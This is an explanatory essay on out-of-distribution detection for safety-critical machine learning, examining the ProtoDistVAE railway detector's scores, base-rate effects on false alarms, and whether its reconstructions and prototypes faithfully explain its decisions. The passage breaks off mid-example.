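# Explaining out-of-distribution decisions in safety-critical machine learning: what a reconstruction can and cannot justify

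## What does it mean to flag an input as out-of-distribution?

Out-of-distribution detection is the branch of machine learning that aims to recognise inputs unlike the data a model learned from. It is needed because an image classifier puts every image into one of its classes, including images that belong in none of them. In a safety-critical system, where a failure can injure people or do serious damage, engineers want a second mechanism that detects such inputs and passes them to a human or a fallback routine. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) dates the term to 2017, although statisticians had studied outliers for decades before that.

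*Enclosing Prototypical Variational Autoencoder for Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Orglmeister, Bochinski and colleagues, 2025) uses video from a camera on a commuter train in ordinary service on the German railways. Software picked out likely objects and labelled them as persons or trains, and people then checked the labels. This produced 8,351 images of persons, 8,340 of trains, and 5,001 of "non-objects", which were neither. A classifier with only these two classes has to label each non-object a person or a train, and it may do so with high confidence.

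For this classifier, images like the persons and trains in its training set are in-distribution (ID), and the non-objects are out-of-distribution (OOD). "Distribution" means the pattern of which inputs turn up and how often, and the training set is a sample from it. Developers usually train under what Yang and colleagues call the closed-world assumption, that later inputs will follow the same pattern. A railway is an open world, where inputs can depart from that pattern in more than one way. A cow on the track would be a semantic shift, a new class for which the classifier has no correct answer. If the system was trained on daylight images, persons and trains filmed at night would be a covariate shift, in which the classes stay the same but their appearance changes. Most OOD research addresses semantic shift. The boundary is unclear in practice, and Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty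 in Machine Learning*, counts even a dog breed missing from a model's training set of other breeds as OOD. He also separates near OOD inputs, which resemble the training data and are hard to detect, from far OOD inputs, which are easy to detect.

What an OOD flag means also depends on what the input is being compared with. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes the data a model has learned from the conditions in which its designers intend it to operate. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese road sign lies outside the intended conditions. A rare European sign lies inside them, but the model may not have learned it if the training set held only a few examples. Both signs can be OOD for the model, but only the Chinese one indicates that the car is somewhere it should not be.

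A model can handle an unfamiliar input correctly and get a familiar one wrong, so "OOD" does not mean "unsafe". *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) tested this on 27 OOD datasets by simulating a perfect detector, which rejects every OOD input and accepts every in-distribution input. The detector still accepted some inputs that the model got wrong, and for several kinds of shift it also rejected many that the model got right.

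### Scores and thresholds

A detector reduces each input x to a single number, the OOD score S(x), and compares it with a threshold τ. If S(x) ≥ τ, the detector flags the input; otherwise it accepts it. Here a higher score always means "more likely OOD", although some papers use scores that are high for familiar inputs. Developers commonly choose τ so that the detector mistakenly flags a fixed share of ID inputs, often 5%.

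Nearly all the variety lies in how a detector computes S(x). There are four main families:

- Classifier confidence: the score is high when the classifier gives no class a high probability, for example S(x) = 1 − max p(class | x).
- Distance: the network turns the input into a list of numbers, its latent representation, and the score is how far that list lies from those of the training data.
- Density: a second model estimates how probable inputs like x are, and S(x) = −log p(x).
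- Reconstruction error: a network compresses the input and rebuilds it, and the score is how far the rebuilt version is from the original.

None of these numbers directly measures whether x came from a different distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism most strongly of confidence-based and distance-based methods. Confidence measures how clearly the classifier favors one of its existing labels over the others. A model trained to tell trucks from cars can confidently label a dog "truck" if some of the dog's features match those it learned for trucks. It can also give low confidence to an image that is ambiguous but in-distribution. Distance fails when the network never learned the features that would distinguish the new input, because its training task didn't require them.

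The other two families have their own weaknesses. Density models often give OOD inputs a higher probability than ID ones, which *Geometry over Density* (2026) calls the "likelihood paradox". Reconstruction error relies on the assumptions, spelled out in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), that ID inputs lie on or near a simple surface within the space of all possible inputs, that the network learns this surface, and that it reconstructs inputs off the surface badly.

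### Autoencoders and prototypes

The reconstruction usually comes from an autoencoder, which is two networks trained together. The encoder f turns the input into a latent representation z = f(x), normally a much shorter list of numbers. The decoder g turns that list into a reconstruction x̂ = g(z) of the same size as the input. Training adjusts both networks to make the reconstruction error d(x, x̂) small on average over the training data, where d is the designers' chosen measure of difference. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, the size Orglmeister and colleagues used, consists of 12,288 numbers. With a latent representation one twenty-fourth as long, the decoder has 512 numbers to work from. The networks can only reconstruct the images well by exploiting regularities in the training data, such as the usual outline of a person. The training objective covers only ID data and has no term that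 makes the networks reconstruct other inputs badly.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) adds randomness. For each input, its encoder produces a distribution over possible latent representations, described by a mean and a spread, and during training the decoder works from a random sample of that distribution. A penalty keeps the distributions close to a prescribed shape, typically a bell curve. This encourages nearby latent points to decode to similar images, and even a point that no input produced can be decoded into an image. In use, the detector of Orglmeister and colleagues decodes the mean instead of a random sample.

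A prototype is a learned point in latent space that stands for a class or part of a class, so that a classifier can label an input by its nearest prototype. In some other designs, the prototype is an actual training example. Because the decoder can turn a learned prototype into an image, a VAE with prototypes can show an operator both the reconstruction of the input and an image of the nearest prototype as possible explanations for each decision.

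### How good is a detector?

The commonest measure is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The name comes from a graph of correct detections against false ones at every possible threshold, but the number has a simpler reading. Draw one OOD input and one ID input at random. AUROC is the probability that the OOD input gets the higher score:

AUROC = P( S(x_OOD) > S(x_ID) )

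Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Li and colleagues trained a small image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs, and a standard distance score reached only 0.537. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on handwritten digits, tested it on pictures of clothing, and got 0.97. The scores still overlapped; some garments received very low uncertainty, and some malformed digits received higher uncertainty than a shirt did.

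AUROC does not depend on a particular threshold, but a working detector needs one. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold τ is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. The abbreviation stands for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", but papers differ on which class is positive. The definition above treats ID as positive, as *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) spells out, so a false positive is a missed OOD input. *Rainproof* (2022), which deals with text generators, treats OOD as positive, so a false positive is an ID input wrongly flagged as OOD.

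*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) reports FPR95 values of 25.80%, 13.79% and 33.55% on three standard image benchmarks. This means that when the threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs, the detector flags roughly 74%, 86% and 66% of OOD inputs.

### Why most flags can be false

Suppose a better detector catches 90% of OOD inputs and accepts 95% of ID inputs. How likely is a flagged input to be OOD?

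It depends almost entirely on how rare OOD inputs are. Write π for the share of inputs that are OOD, c for the share of those that the detector catches, and f for the share of ID inputs that it flags by mistake. Then the share of flags that are correct, called the precision, is

precision = πc / (πc + (1 − π)f)

With c = 0.9 and f = 0.05, every 1,000 inputs give on average:

| OOD inputs | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
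|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 1 in 100 | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9 | about 50 | under 2% |

The detector is identical in all four rows. The top row is close to the conditions of the railway test, where Orglmeister and colleagues set all 5,001 non-objects against about 5,000 held-out persons and trains. The bottom row is an assumption about service, though not a wild one for a system that mostly meets what its designers planned for. If such a system examined ten image patches a second, an operator would get a false alarm every two seconds on average and a genuine one about every two minutes. (Video frames resemble their neighbours, so in reality the alarms would come in bursts.)

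Catching more OOD inputs hardly improves precision. In the bottom row, raising c from 90% to 100% increases it only from 1.8% to 2.0%. For half the flags to be correct with c still at 90%, the detector would have to flag fewer than one ID input in a thousand, and a threshold that lenient will usually let more OOD inputs through. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false alarm rate is also what limits software that watches computer networks for break-ins. His argument has held up in practice. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements from a security operations centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or about two to thirteen, were true attacks.

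People still assume that a detector's precision in one setting will hold in another. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) measured the error this causes. One detector averaged 95.5% precision on two pools of data where the target was common, but its precision was 18.3% on a third pool, where about one item in ten was a target. The formula above predicted 17.7% from that pool's own rates.

The false alarm rate can drift too. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) found that a single threshold produces different false alarm rates for different ID classes, so the overall rate changes with the mix of classes. If the railway detector wrongly flagged people more often than trains, a crowded platform would cause more false alarms than an empty one.

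In the rare-event case, then, only about one flag in fifty marks a genuine OOD input. Explanations therefore also need to help operators recognise false alarms. Hodge and colleagues warn that too many false alarms slow a system down and make operators distrustful, so they may dismiss a correct flag.

### What an explanation has to answer

A good explanation shows why the detector flagged this input instead of accepting it, that is, why its score S(x) is at or above the threshold τ when most inputs showing a person or a train score below it. It should identify what in the input raised the score and show that this raised it enough to cross the threshold. How the model classifies the input is a separate question, and so is whether the input is really new, which the operator has to decide with the explanation's help.

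What an out-of-distribution flag means depends on the kind of score the detector uses. Suppose two detectors both flag an image of a person carrying a large umbrella. The confidence-based detector may have flagged it because "person" and "train" received nearly equal scores, and the reconstruction-based detector because its decoder could not reconstruct the umbrella. Circling the umbrella in the image would seem a reasonable explanation of either flag, but it would be correct only for the reconstruction-based detector.

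Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect the process that produced the decision. An explanation can be either without the other. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with persuasive reasons that have nothing to do with how the model reached it. The equivalent for OOD detection would be a picture that makes every flag look justified when fewer than 2% of them are correct.

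Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people whether an explanation makes sense, or checking whether they decide better with it, does not test whether it is faithful. People cannot judge faithfulness by eye, since "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary". Against the second test, they imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it, because the nicer-looking explanations go with correct answers, but they would learn nothing from the highlighting about how the model works. Similarly, an explanation of an OOD flag could help operators weed out false alarms without being faithful, and a perfectly faithful one, such as a printout of 512 latent numbers, could be useless to them. Which property matters more depends on whether someone needs to act on a flag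 or to learn why the detector behaves as it does.

Jacovi and Goldberg also caution that a designer's claim that a model is interpretable by construction needs testing like any other. They add that faithfulness is better treated as a matter of degree, since any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. How to measure that degree is still unsettled, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

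Work on explaining OOD detectors in particular started late. In *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors*, Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) observed that researchers had concentrated on detecting OOD inputs more accurately and had left the explanation of detectors "largely unexplored". They wanted explanations that let a user tell an understandable mistake from a misbehaving detector, which is close to what users need when faced with the false alarms. Researchers have since produced heatmaps and counterfactuals, which are changed versions of an input that would receive a different decision. *STOOD-X methodology* (2025) describes a detector with a separate stage for generating explanations. The railway detector also belongs to this small group, and its designers present its reconstructions and prototypes as a way to make its decisions transparent.

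## How does a detector that reconstructs its input decide, and what does it show?

Orglmeister and colleagues call their railway detector ProtoDistVAE. They developed it for Digitale Schiene Deutschland, a programme to automate the German railway, and first presented it at a 2024 workshop on computer safety. One model does two jobs: it labels an image as a person or a train, and it scores how unfamiliar the image is. Each image goes through five steps:

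1. The encoder produces the latent representation z.
2. The detector measures how far z lies from each prototype.
3. It converts those distances into class probabilities and a distance-based OOD score.
4. The decoder produces the reconstruction x̂, and a separate, ready-made network measures how much x̂ differs from the image x. That difference is another OOD score.
5. The detector puts the two scores on a common scale, merges them and compares the result with a threshold.

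The operator can look at the reconstruction from step 4 and at images that the decoder makes from the prototypes. Step 5 produces the flag, and these pictures can explain it only to the extent that the decision depends on them.

### ProtoVAE, the parent model

The prototypes come from an earlier classifier, *ProtoVAE* (Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues, 2022), which was designed to supply its own explanations. The paper calls such a model "transparent" if it classifies using its concepts (here, the prototypes) without a complex black box, and if people can view those concepts as images. Both conditions concern how the model is built, and neither requires that anyone understand the images. The encoder, which determines where each input image lands among the prototypes, is still an ordinary multi-layer network, so a person can follow only what happens after that step.

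ProtoVAE has several prototypes per class, five or ten in the main experiments. It compares z with each prototype φ using a similarity score:

sim(z, φ) = log( (‖z − φ‖² + 1) / (‖z − φ‖² + ε) )

‖z − φ‖ is the straight-line distance between z and the prototype φ, and ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite when z equals φ. With a tiny ε, the score falls from about 0.105 at distance 3 to about 0.001 at distance 30. A linear layer then multiplies each similarity score by a learned weight and adds up the results for each class.

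Training minimises the sum of three losses:

- The prediction loss is the cross-entropy, −log p(correct class), averaged over the training images. It is large when the model gives the right class a low probability.
- The orthonormality loss pushes the prototypes of a class to point in different directions from their common centre. Without it they tend to collapse into one point, and the extra prototypes add nothing.
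- The VAE loss has two parts. The squared pixel difference ‖x − x̂‖² trains the networks to reconstruct. A Kullback–Leibler term, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, pulls each image's latent distribution towards the prototypes of its own class, with more weight on the most similar ones.

Gautam and colleagues removed some of these terms to see what each contributed on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The full model classified 99.4% of test digits correctly, and the model without the orthonormality loss 99.2%. Without the Kullback–Leibler term accuracy fell to 58.8% on average, and the prototypes decoded into unreliable images. (Removing both terms left accuracy at 98.9%, so the collapse seems to come from spreading the prototypes out with nothing to hold the data near them.)

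The prototype images were often blurry, especially for varied photographs. Gautam and colleagues regard some blur as a good sign, because a prototype represents the average of a group of images. But they concede that such explanations "can only be as good as the decoder". Using more prototypes per class gave sharper images, as did giving the reconstruction loss more weight. They recommend the heavier weight for safety-critical uses that need clearer explanations.

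One of their experiments shows why it helps to look at prototypes. A model that told male from female faces with 98.2% accuracy had a male prototype among the female faces in latent space. They guessed that it helped with long-haired men, whom no other male prototype represented. They advise inspecting the prototypes thoroughly before using the model in a safety-critical setting, in case it has learned a spurious cue or a hidden trigger.

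Blanchard, Ducottet and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoGMVAE*, trained ProtoVAE to sort handwritten digits into odd and even, using 20 prototypes. A good set would include at least one prototype for each of the ten digits. Most of ProtoVAE's prototypes instead decoded into abstract shapes, a fault that inspecting the decoded pictures can reveal. When the researchers counted which prototype lay nearest to each test image, a few prototypes accounted for nearly all the images, and others lay in regions far from any data. The decoded pictures do not show which prototypes are unused.

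Blanchard and colleagues were proposing a rival model of their own, which represented every digit but was slightly less accurate than ProtoVAE on all four of their standard datasets. They did not test ProtoDistVAE. Its training differs in that it keeps the data close to the prototypes, which might help, but someone would have to repeat the count with ProtoDistVAE to find out.

### From distances to a class and a score

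ProtoDistVAE drops the learned linear layer and classifies by distance directly. With one prototype per class, the probability of class k is

p(k | z) = exp(−(d_k/α)^β) / Σ_j exp(−(d_j/α)^β)

where d_k is the distance from z to the prototype of class k, α sets how fast the probability falls with distance, and β sets the shape of the fall. This is the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. With β = 2, the value that Orglmeister and colleagues use, each prototype is the centre of a bell curve, and the bell curves together define the in-distribution region. The nearest prototype always wins, whereas in ProtoVAE the learned weights could make a prototype count for or against any class.

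A classification loss on these probabilities is lower when an image is nearer to the right prototype than to the wrong one, at any distance, so it would not keep the data near the prototypes. The designers add a restriction loss, which encloses the training images in a compact region around the prototypes of their class. This loss must not squeeze them into single points, because if every train had the same latent representation, the decoder could only return the same train each time.

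The detector can derive its distance-based OOD score in two ways. One is the confidence score, 1 − max p(k | z). The other is the distance ratio:

DistRatio = (distance to the predicted class's prototype) / (sum of distances to all prototypes)

For two classes the ratio runs from 0, on top of a prototype, to 0.5, equally far from both.

Both scores compare z's distances to the prototypes, so neither measures how far away z is. Suppose z is 3 units from the person prototype and 5 from the train prototype. The ratio is 3/8 = 0.375. Distances of 30 and 50 give the same ratio, although z is ten times further from both prototypes. With α = β = 2, the softmax confidence even rises, from 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or 98.2%, to a number that a computer rounds to 100%.

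The comparison needs some care, because the two pairs cannot come from the same two prototypes. A point 3 units from one and 5 from the other means that the prototypes are at most 8 apart, while 30 and 50 would put them at least 20 apart. So it helps to fix the prototypes 8 units apart and move only the input:

| Where z lies | Distance to person | Distance to train | DistRatio | Confidence in "person" |
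|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway between the prototypes | 4 | 4 | 0.500 | 50% |
| Between them, nearer to person | 3 | 5 | 0.375 | 98.2% |
| The same, but moved 40 units sideways | 40.1 | 40.3 | 0.499 | 98.2% |
| 30 units beyond the person prototype | 30 | 38 | 0.441 | about 100% |

Within a single detector, the distance ratio approaches 0.5 as an input moves far away in any direction, but the confidence does not. Moving the input sideways adds the same amount to both squared distances, so the probability, which depends on their difference, stays the same. Moving it outwards past the person prototype keeps raising the probability of "person".

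These results follow from the formulas, and Orglmeister and colleagues did not measure how often real images land in such places. Ordinary classifiers have a similar weakness. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) warns that class probabilities can show high confidence for abnormal inputs far from the decision boundary, and recommends scoring the distance to the closest class instead. *CORE* (2026) attributes the problem to the part of the latent representation that the classifier doesn't use. Anything unusual in that part has no effect on a confidence score, as in the sideways row of the table.

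Plain distances (β = 1) would not remove the problem. According to *Revisiting One-vs-All Classifiers for Predictive Uncertainty and Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2020), a softmax over plain distances produces unbounded regions of uniform confidence. But the confidence stops growing, and *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) reports that plain distances detected OOD inputs better than squared ones in its networks. This is some evidence against β = 2, though neither paper's networks were autoencoders with a restriction loss.

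On the railway data, the confidence score did slightly better than the distance ratio, probably because few OOD images land far beyond the prototypes. When ProtoDistVAE was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, images from CIFAR-100, which has other classes, landed mainly between the prototypes, where confidence is low, as it should be. For OOD images that land close to a prototype or beyond it, the detector relies on the reconstruction error.

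### Measuring the reconstruction with LPIPS

The simplest reconstruction error is the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between corresponding pixels. If a decoder's input does not determine exactly where an edge belongs, the decoder minimises the expected squared error by averaging the possible images, which blurs the edge. The MSE stays small even though the result looks badly wrong to a person.

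ProtoDistVAE uses LPIPS instead, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, built it from networks that other researchers had trained for tasks such as classifying photographs. Both images pass through such a network, and LPIPS compares the internal activations that they cause:

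LPIPS(x, x̂) = Σ_l (1 / H_l W_l) Σ_h,w ‖ w_l ⊙ (y_l,h,w − ŷ_l,h,w) ‖²

At each layer l and position (h, w), the network produces two lists of activations, y for the original and ŷ for the reconstruction. LPIPS scales both to unit norm, subtracts one from the other, multiplies each entry by the matching weight in w_l (written ⊙), squares the results and adds them up. It then averages these sums over the H_l × W_l positions in each layer and adds the averages across layers.

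The weights come from human judgments. Zhang and colleagues showed people a patch of 64 by 64 pixels with two distorted versions and asked which version was closer to the original. They scored each measure by how often it agreed with an individual answer, so guessing would score 50%. People agreed with one another 73.9% of the time, which is a rough ceiling. Squared pixel error reached 63.2%, and two established measures of image quality did about the same. The classification networks reached between 67% and 69% even before any tuning of the weights, which closes only about half of the gap between pixel error and people.

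When trained with MSE on CIFAR-10, ProtoDistVAE produced blurry reconstructions of both in-distribution and OOD images. Training with LPIPS preserved more of the content, and reconstructions of OOD images began to differ visibly from their originals. LPIPS was also generally the better detection score, even for models trained with MSE.

LPIPS also adds another opaque network to the decision. An operator can compare the input with the reconstruction by eye, but the error that contributes to the flag is computed from activations that are not displayed. Zhang and colleagues deliberately used small patches to focus on low-level differences, such as noise, blur and colour shifts, rather than meaning. LPIPS may therefore give a high error to a reconstruction that has the right object with the wrong texture, and the operator would have trouble seeing why.

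### Merging the two scores

The reason for using both scores comes from Zhou (2022), in *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*. His argument separates two places where the encoder can put an OOD input. If it lands inside the region that ID images occupy in latent space, the decoder turns it into something like an ID image, so the reconstruction differs from the input and the error is large. If it lands outside that region, the decoder may do anything, including reconstruct it perfectly. An all-black image, in which every number is zero, is Zhou's example: an autoencoder that only multiplies its inputs and never adds a constant must return all zeros. A small error is therefore good evidence only for an input that also lies inside the region:

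P(x is ID) = F(reconstruction error) × P(z lies in the ID region)

where F is a function that falls as the error grows. An earlier paper, *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2018), had already combined reconstruction error with a distance in latent space, and cites still earlier work that did so.

Zhou then reconstructed a classifier's internal features instead of the image, because recovering every pixel takes a large latent space full of detail irrelevant to OOD detection. This worked very well in his tests, with a best FPR95 of 0.2%. ProtoDistVAE can't do the same and still produce pictures. Its latent representation for the displayed railway prototypes has 4,096 numbers, a third as many as the image.

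ProtoDistVAE does not multiply probabilities. It first rescales each score λ by the range it has on validation images, which are ID images held back from training:

λ̃ = (λ − λ_lower) / (λ_upper − λ_lower)

Here λ_lower and λ_upper are a low and a high percentile of the validation scores. Suppose LPIPS errors on familiar images mostly run from 0.10 to 0.30. An error of 0.18 then becomes 0.4, and an error of 0.36 becomes 1.3, somewhat above the usual range. Converting the distance-based score in the same way makes the two scores comparable.

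The designers then consider two ways of merging them. The L∞ norm takes the larger of the two, and the L2 norm takes the square root of the sum of their squares. With a threshold of 1:

| Distance-based score | Reconstruction score | L∞ (maximum) | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.4 | 1.3, flag | 1.36, flag |
| 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.3, flag | 1.36, flag |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8, accept | 1.13, flag |

The maximum flags an input if either score is out of range, which is close to Zhou's reasoning. The L2 norm also flags inputs that are moderately odd on both scores. In practice each rule would get its own threshold, so the L2 norm doesn't necessarily flag more inputs overall. The published railway results use the maximum.

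The top two rows have the same merged score for opposite reasons, which makes a flag hard to explain. In the top row, the detector reconstructed the image well and flagged it because of where it lies among the prototypes. An operator who compares the input with the reconstruction will find them much alike and may conclude that the flag is a mistake. In the second row, the reconstruction is poor, so comparing it with the input helps explain the flag. The detector has already computed the two normalised scores, and showing them next to the reconstruction would distinguish these cases.

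### How well it detects

On the railway images, the best version of the detector combined LPIPS with the confidence score and reached an AUROC of 88.8%, while LPIPS with the distance ratio reached 87.9%. Orglmeister and colleagues compared these results with those of ten other methods, and only PixMix, which trains a classifier on artificially altered images, was in the same range. The detector distinguished people from trains with about 99.5% accuracy, similar to the other methods, so providing explanations did not reduce its accuracy on that task.

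The designers are frank that the data suited their method. The cameras saw persons and trains from the same angles, with little variation in weather, lighting or colour, and a VAE can model such a narrow set of images more or less completely. The standard benchmarks show what happens with more variety. These are AUROC values for the confidence score alone, without LPIPS, with a latent representation one twenty-fourth the size of the image:

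| Training data | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 91.4% | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 76.3% | 76.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 64.5% | 62.2% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 67.3% | 78.6% |

Using both scores together, ProtoDistVAE outperformed the compared methods on the MNIST benchmarks and did about as well as them on CIFAR-10, but it did worse on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. It also correctly classified fewer than half of the ordinary test images on CIFAR-100. Its designers suggest that classification and OOD detection interfere with each other when they share a latent space, and that larger images are harder to reconstruct.

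VAEs themselves do not seem to be the obstacle. *DisCoPatch* (2025) also uses a VAE and reports an AUROC of 95.5% for detecting corrupted ImageNet photographs and 95.0% on near-OOD benchmarks. Its score comes from a second network, which is trained using the VAE's imperfect outputs to recognise the boundary of the familiar data. These figures are much higher than ProtoDistVAE's, although the tests differ, so the two sets of results are not strictly comparable.

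The ProtoDistVAE paper reports that the model outperforms ProtoVAE, which it is based on, "in almost all benchmarks" when both use the confidence score. Across twelve tests, each run at three sizes of latent representation, ProtoDistVAE was ahead in 23 of the 36 comparisons, behind in 11 and equal in two. Its gains on ImageNet were large at two of the sizes, but at the smallest size neither model did better than chance. Using direct distances and the restriction loss seems to help overall, but less consistently than "almost all" suggests.

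### What the user sees

ProtoDistVAE offers three kinds of picture: a reconstruction of the current image, images decoded from the prototypes, and a map of the latent space.

Reconstructions of railway images were usually better for persons and trains than for non-objects. Stations and other regular structures often came out resembling trains, and background images often came out resembling persons. Zhou's account predicts this, because the decoder learned only from persons and trains, so an OOD image that lands in their region will come out looking like one or the other. The person-like shape then raises the reconstruction error and can contribute to a correct flag.

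An operator who does not know this could misread the picture. Suppose the camera films a hedge, the detector flags it, and the screen displays a blurred human figure labelled "reconstruction". The operator could conclude that someone is standing in the hedge. If the detector instead fails to flag the hedge and labels it a person, the same figure looks like a reason to believe the label. Researchers can test by experiment whether such a picture explains a decision at all.

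The prototype images do not depend on the current input, so an engineer can check before the system goes into service whether the "person" prototypes look like people, much as Gautam and colleagues recommend. The prototypes were recognisable for MNIST and the railway data, but less expressive for CIFAR-10.

The map comes from UMAP, an algorithm designed to keep neighbouring points together when it lays out a space with many dimensions in two. The classes form separate clusters on the MNIST map and run into each other on the CIFAR-10 map, which fits the detection results. But a UMAP layout can distort distances, so a point that appears between two clusters on the map may not lie between them in the latent space, and the detector uses only the latent space. Blanchard and colleagues give this distortion as their reason for counting each prototype's nearest images instead of relying on the map.

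### The case for calling it transparent

Orglmeister and colleagues have a reasonable argument for their design. The class depends on distances to prototypes, and the decoder can turn every prototype into an image, so a person can assess which properties the network has extracted from the data and which features it associates with each class. The reconstruction shows which features the model connects with an individual input. The map shows where the method should work and where classes overlap. Familiar images that fall between prototypes are worth a closer look because they may be unusual members of their class or good candidates for further training. The reconstruction error can expose an image that the classifier has confidently placed in the wrong region. They contrast their design with PixMix, which detects OOD inputs about as well on the railway data but has no model of that data to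 inspect.

Much of the argument concerns developers who want to know what the model has learned, and for them it is fairly convincing. A developer who sees hedges reconstructed as people learns something useful about the decoder and can collect more images of hedges. The argument is weaker for an operator who has a few seconds to assess one flag, because none of the three pictures shows the normalised scores, the threshold or the LPIPS activations.

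The designers write that their approach "enables human insights into the classification and OOD detection process", but they did not test it on users. Their evidence is example pictures and their own interpretation of them. They know how the decoder works and which images were non-objects, but a train operator would usually know neither.

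## Does a picture of what the model represents explain why it decided?

Consider again the hedge that the railway detector reconstructs as a blurred human figure. If the detector flags the hedge, an operator could take the figure as support for three different claims:

- About the representation: the latent numbers retain something person-like from this image.
- About the decision: the score crossed the threshold because the hedge came out looking like a person.
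- About the world: the flag was right, because the image shows neither a person nor a train.

Someone has to look at the hedge to settle the claim about the world, which is independent of the claim about the decision. If the detector flags a passenger because its decoder could not reconstruct her umbrella, "the decoder failed on the umbrella" is a true explanation of a false alarm. A detector can also be right to flag a damaged part but do so because of something irrelevant in the background.

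A reconstruction best supports the claim about the representation, because the decoder receives only z. If the decoder reproduces the colours of both red and white trains, z must carry the colour. A single picture is weaker evidence than this comparison, because the decoder fills gaps with whatever is typical of its training data. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct mental images from brain activity, describes how a powerful image generator can produce a photorealistic picture from very little information. As that information shrinks to nothing, the output becomes the generator's typical example of the class. The figure in the hedge might mean that z contains a head and shoulders, or only that z lies nearer to persons than to trains and the decoder supplied the rest.

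A weak decoder causes the opposite error by leaving out details that z contains. Changing one property of the input at a time and checking whether the picture changes to match would help with both problems, but it would not explain the decision.

### Retained information may go unused

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared the information a network retains with the information it uses. They trained a vision transformer to count up to ten black squares and rectangles on a grid, and it learned to do so without mistakes. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers, called a token, which it carries through its layers. To see what a token retained, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the count from it. To see what the network used, they ran it on two images with different counts,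 copied a token from one run into the other, and checked whether the answer changed.

In the last layers, the probe could read the count from an object's token more than 90% of the time, but swapping that token had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the probe did much worse, yet copying over the token of an object present in both images could change the answer from 1 to 2 or from 2 to 1. The pattern held across 20 pairs of images. The result comes from one model tested on artificial images, and Huang and Chang call their account of the cause preliminary. It still shows that an answer can depend on information a probe reads poorly and not on information it reads well.

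A decoder does much the same job as the probe, with an image as its output instead of a count. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) puts the point formally. A readout can recover some property M from a representation even though, for every pair of values m₁ and m₂,

P(decision | do(M = m₁)) = P(decision | do(M = m₂))

Here do(M = m) means that someone sets the property to m rather than observing that value. If a latent representation had two numbers, one for brightness and one for shape, and the OOD score depended only on shape, then changing the input's brightness would change the reconstruction but not the flag.

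Sparse autoencoders break a network's activations down into features. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) argues that rebuilding the activations well does not guarantee that those features matter to the network's behaviour. To test whether a network uses some information, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recommends removing or changing that information and checking whether later computations change as expected. The paper adds that an effect shows that a component matters, but not what it does. A small effect doesn't prove that the component was unimportant, because later parts of the network can compensate for the change.

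### Three tests

For a picture that is supposed to explain an OOD flag, this suggests three questions:

- Does the detector compute the displayed thing on the way to the score?
- Could another input produce the same picture and get the opposite decision?
- Does changing what is shown change the decision?

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) apply a similar standard to feature visualisations, images synthesised to activate one unit of a network as strongly as possible. They call a method unreliable if someone can change the picture without changing how the unit behaves. Their formula for this definition, however, describes the converse, in which two units have the same picture but behave differently. Either failure is a problem for an explanation, so it makes sense to test for both.

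The answers depend on the score as well as on the picture:

| | Reconstruction, when the score is reconstruction error | Reconstruction, when the score is latent distance | Decoded prototype, when the score is latent distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the way to the score? | Yes | No | Its vector is, its picture is not |
| Same picture, opposite decision? | Possible | Possible if the decoder hides a relevant difference | Possible, since many inputs share a prototype |
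| Does changing the picture change the score? | Yes | No | No |

### When the score is the reconstruction error

A tiny autoencoder shows why the reconstruction is not enough even in the most favourable column. Let each input be a pair of numbers, and let the autoencoder keep only its position along the diagonal direction (1, 1):

z = (x₁ + x₂)/√2

x̂ = ((x₁ + x₂)/2, (x₁ + x₂)/2)

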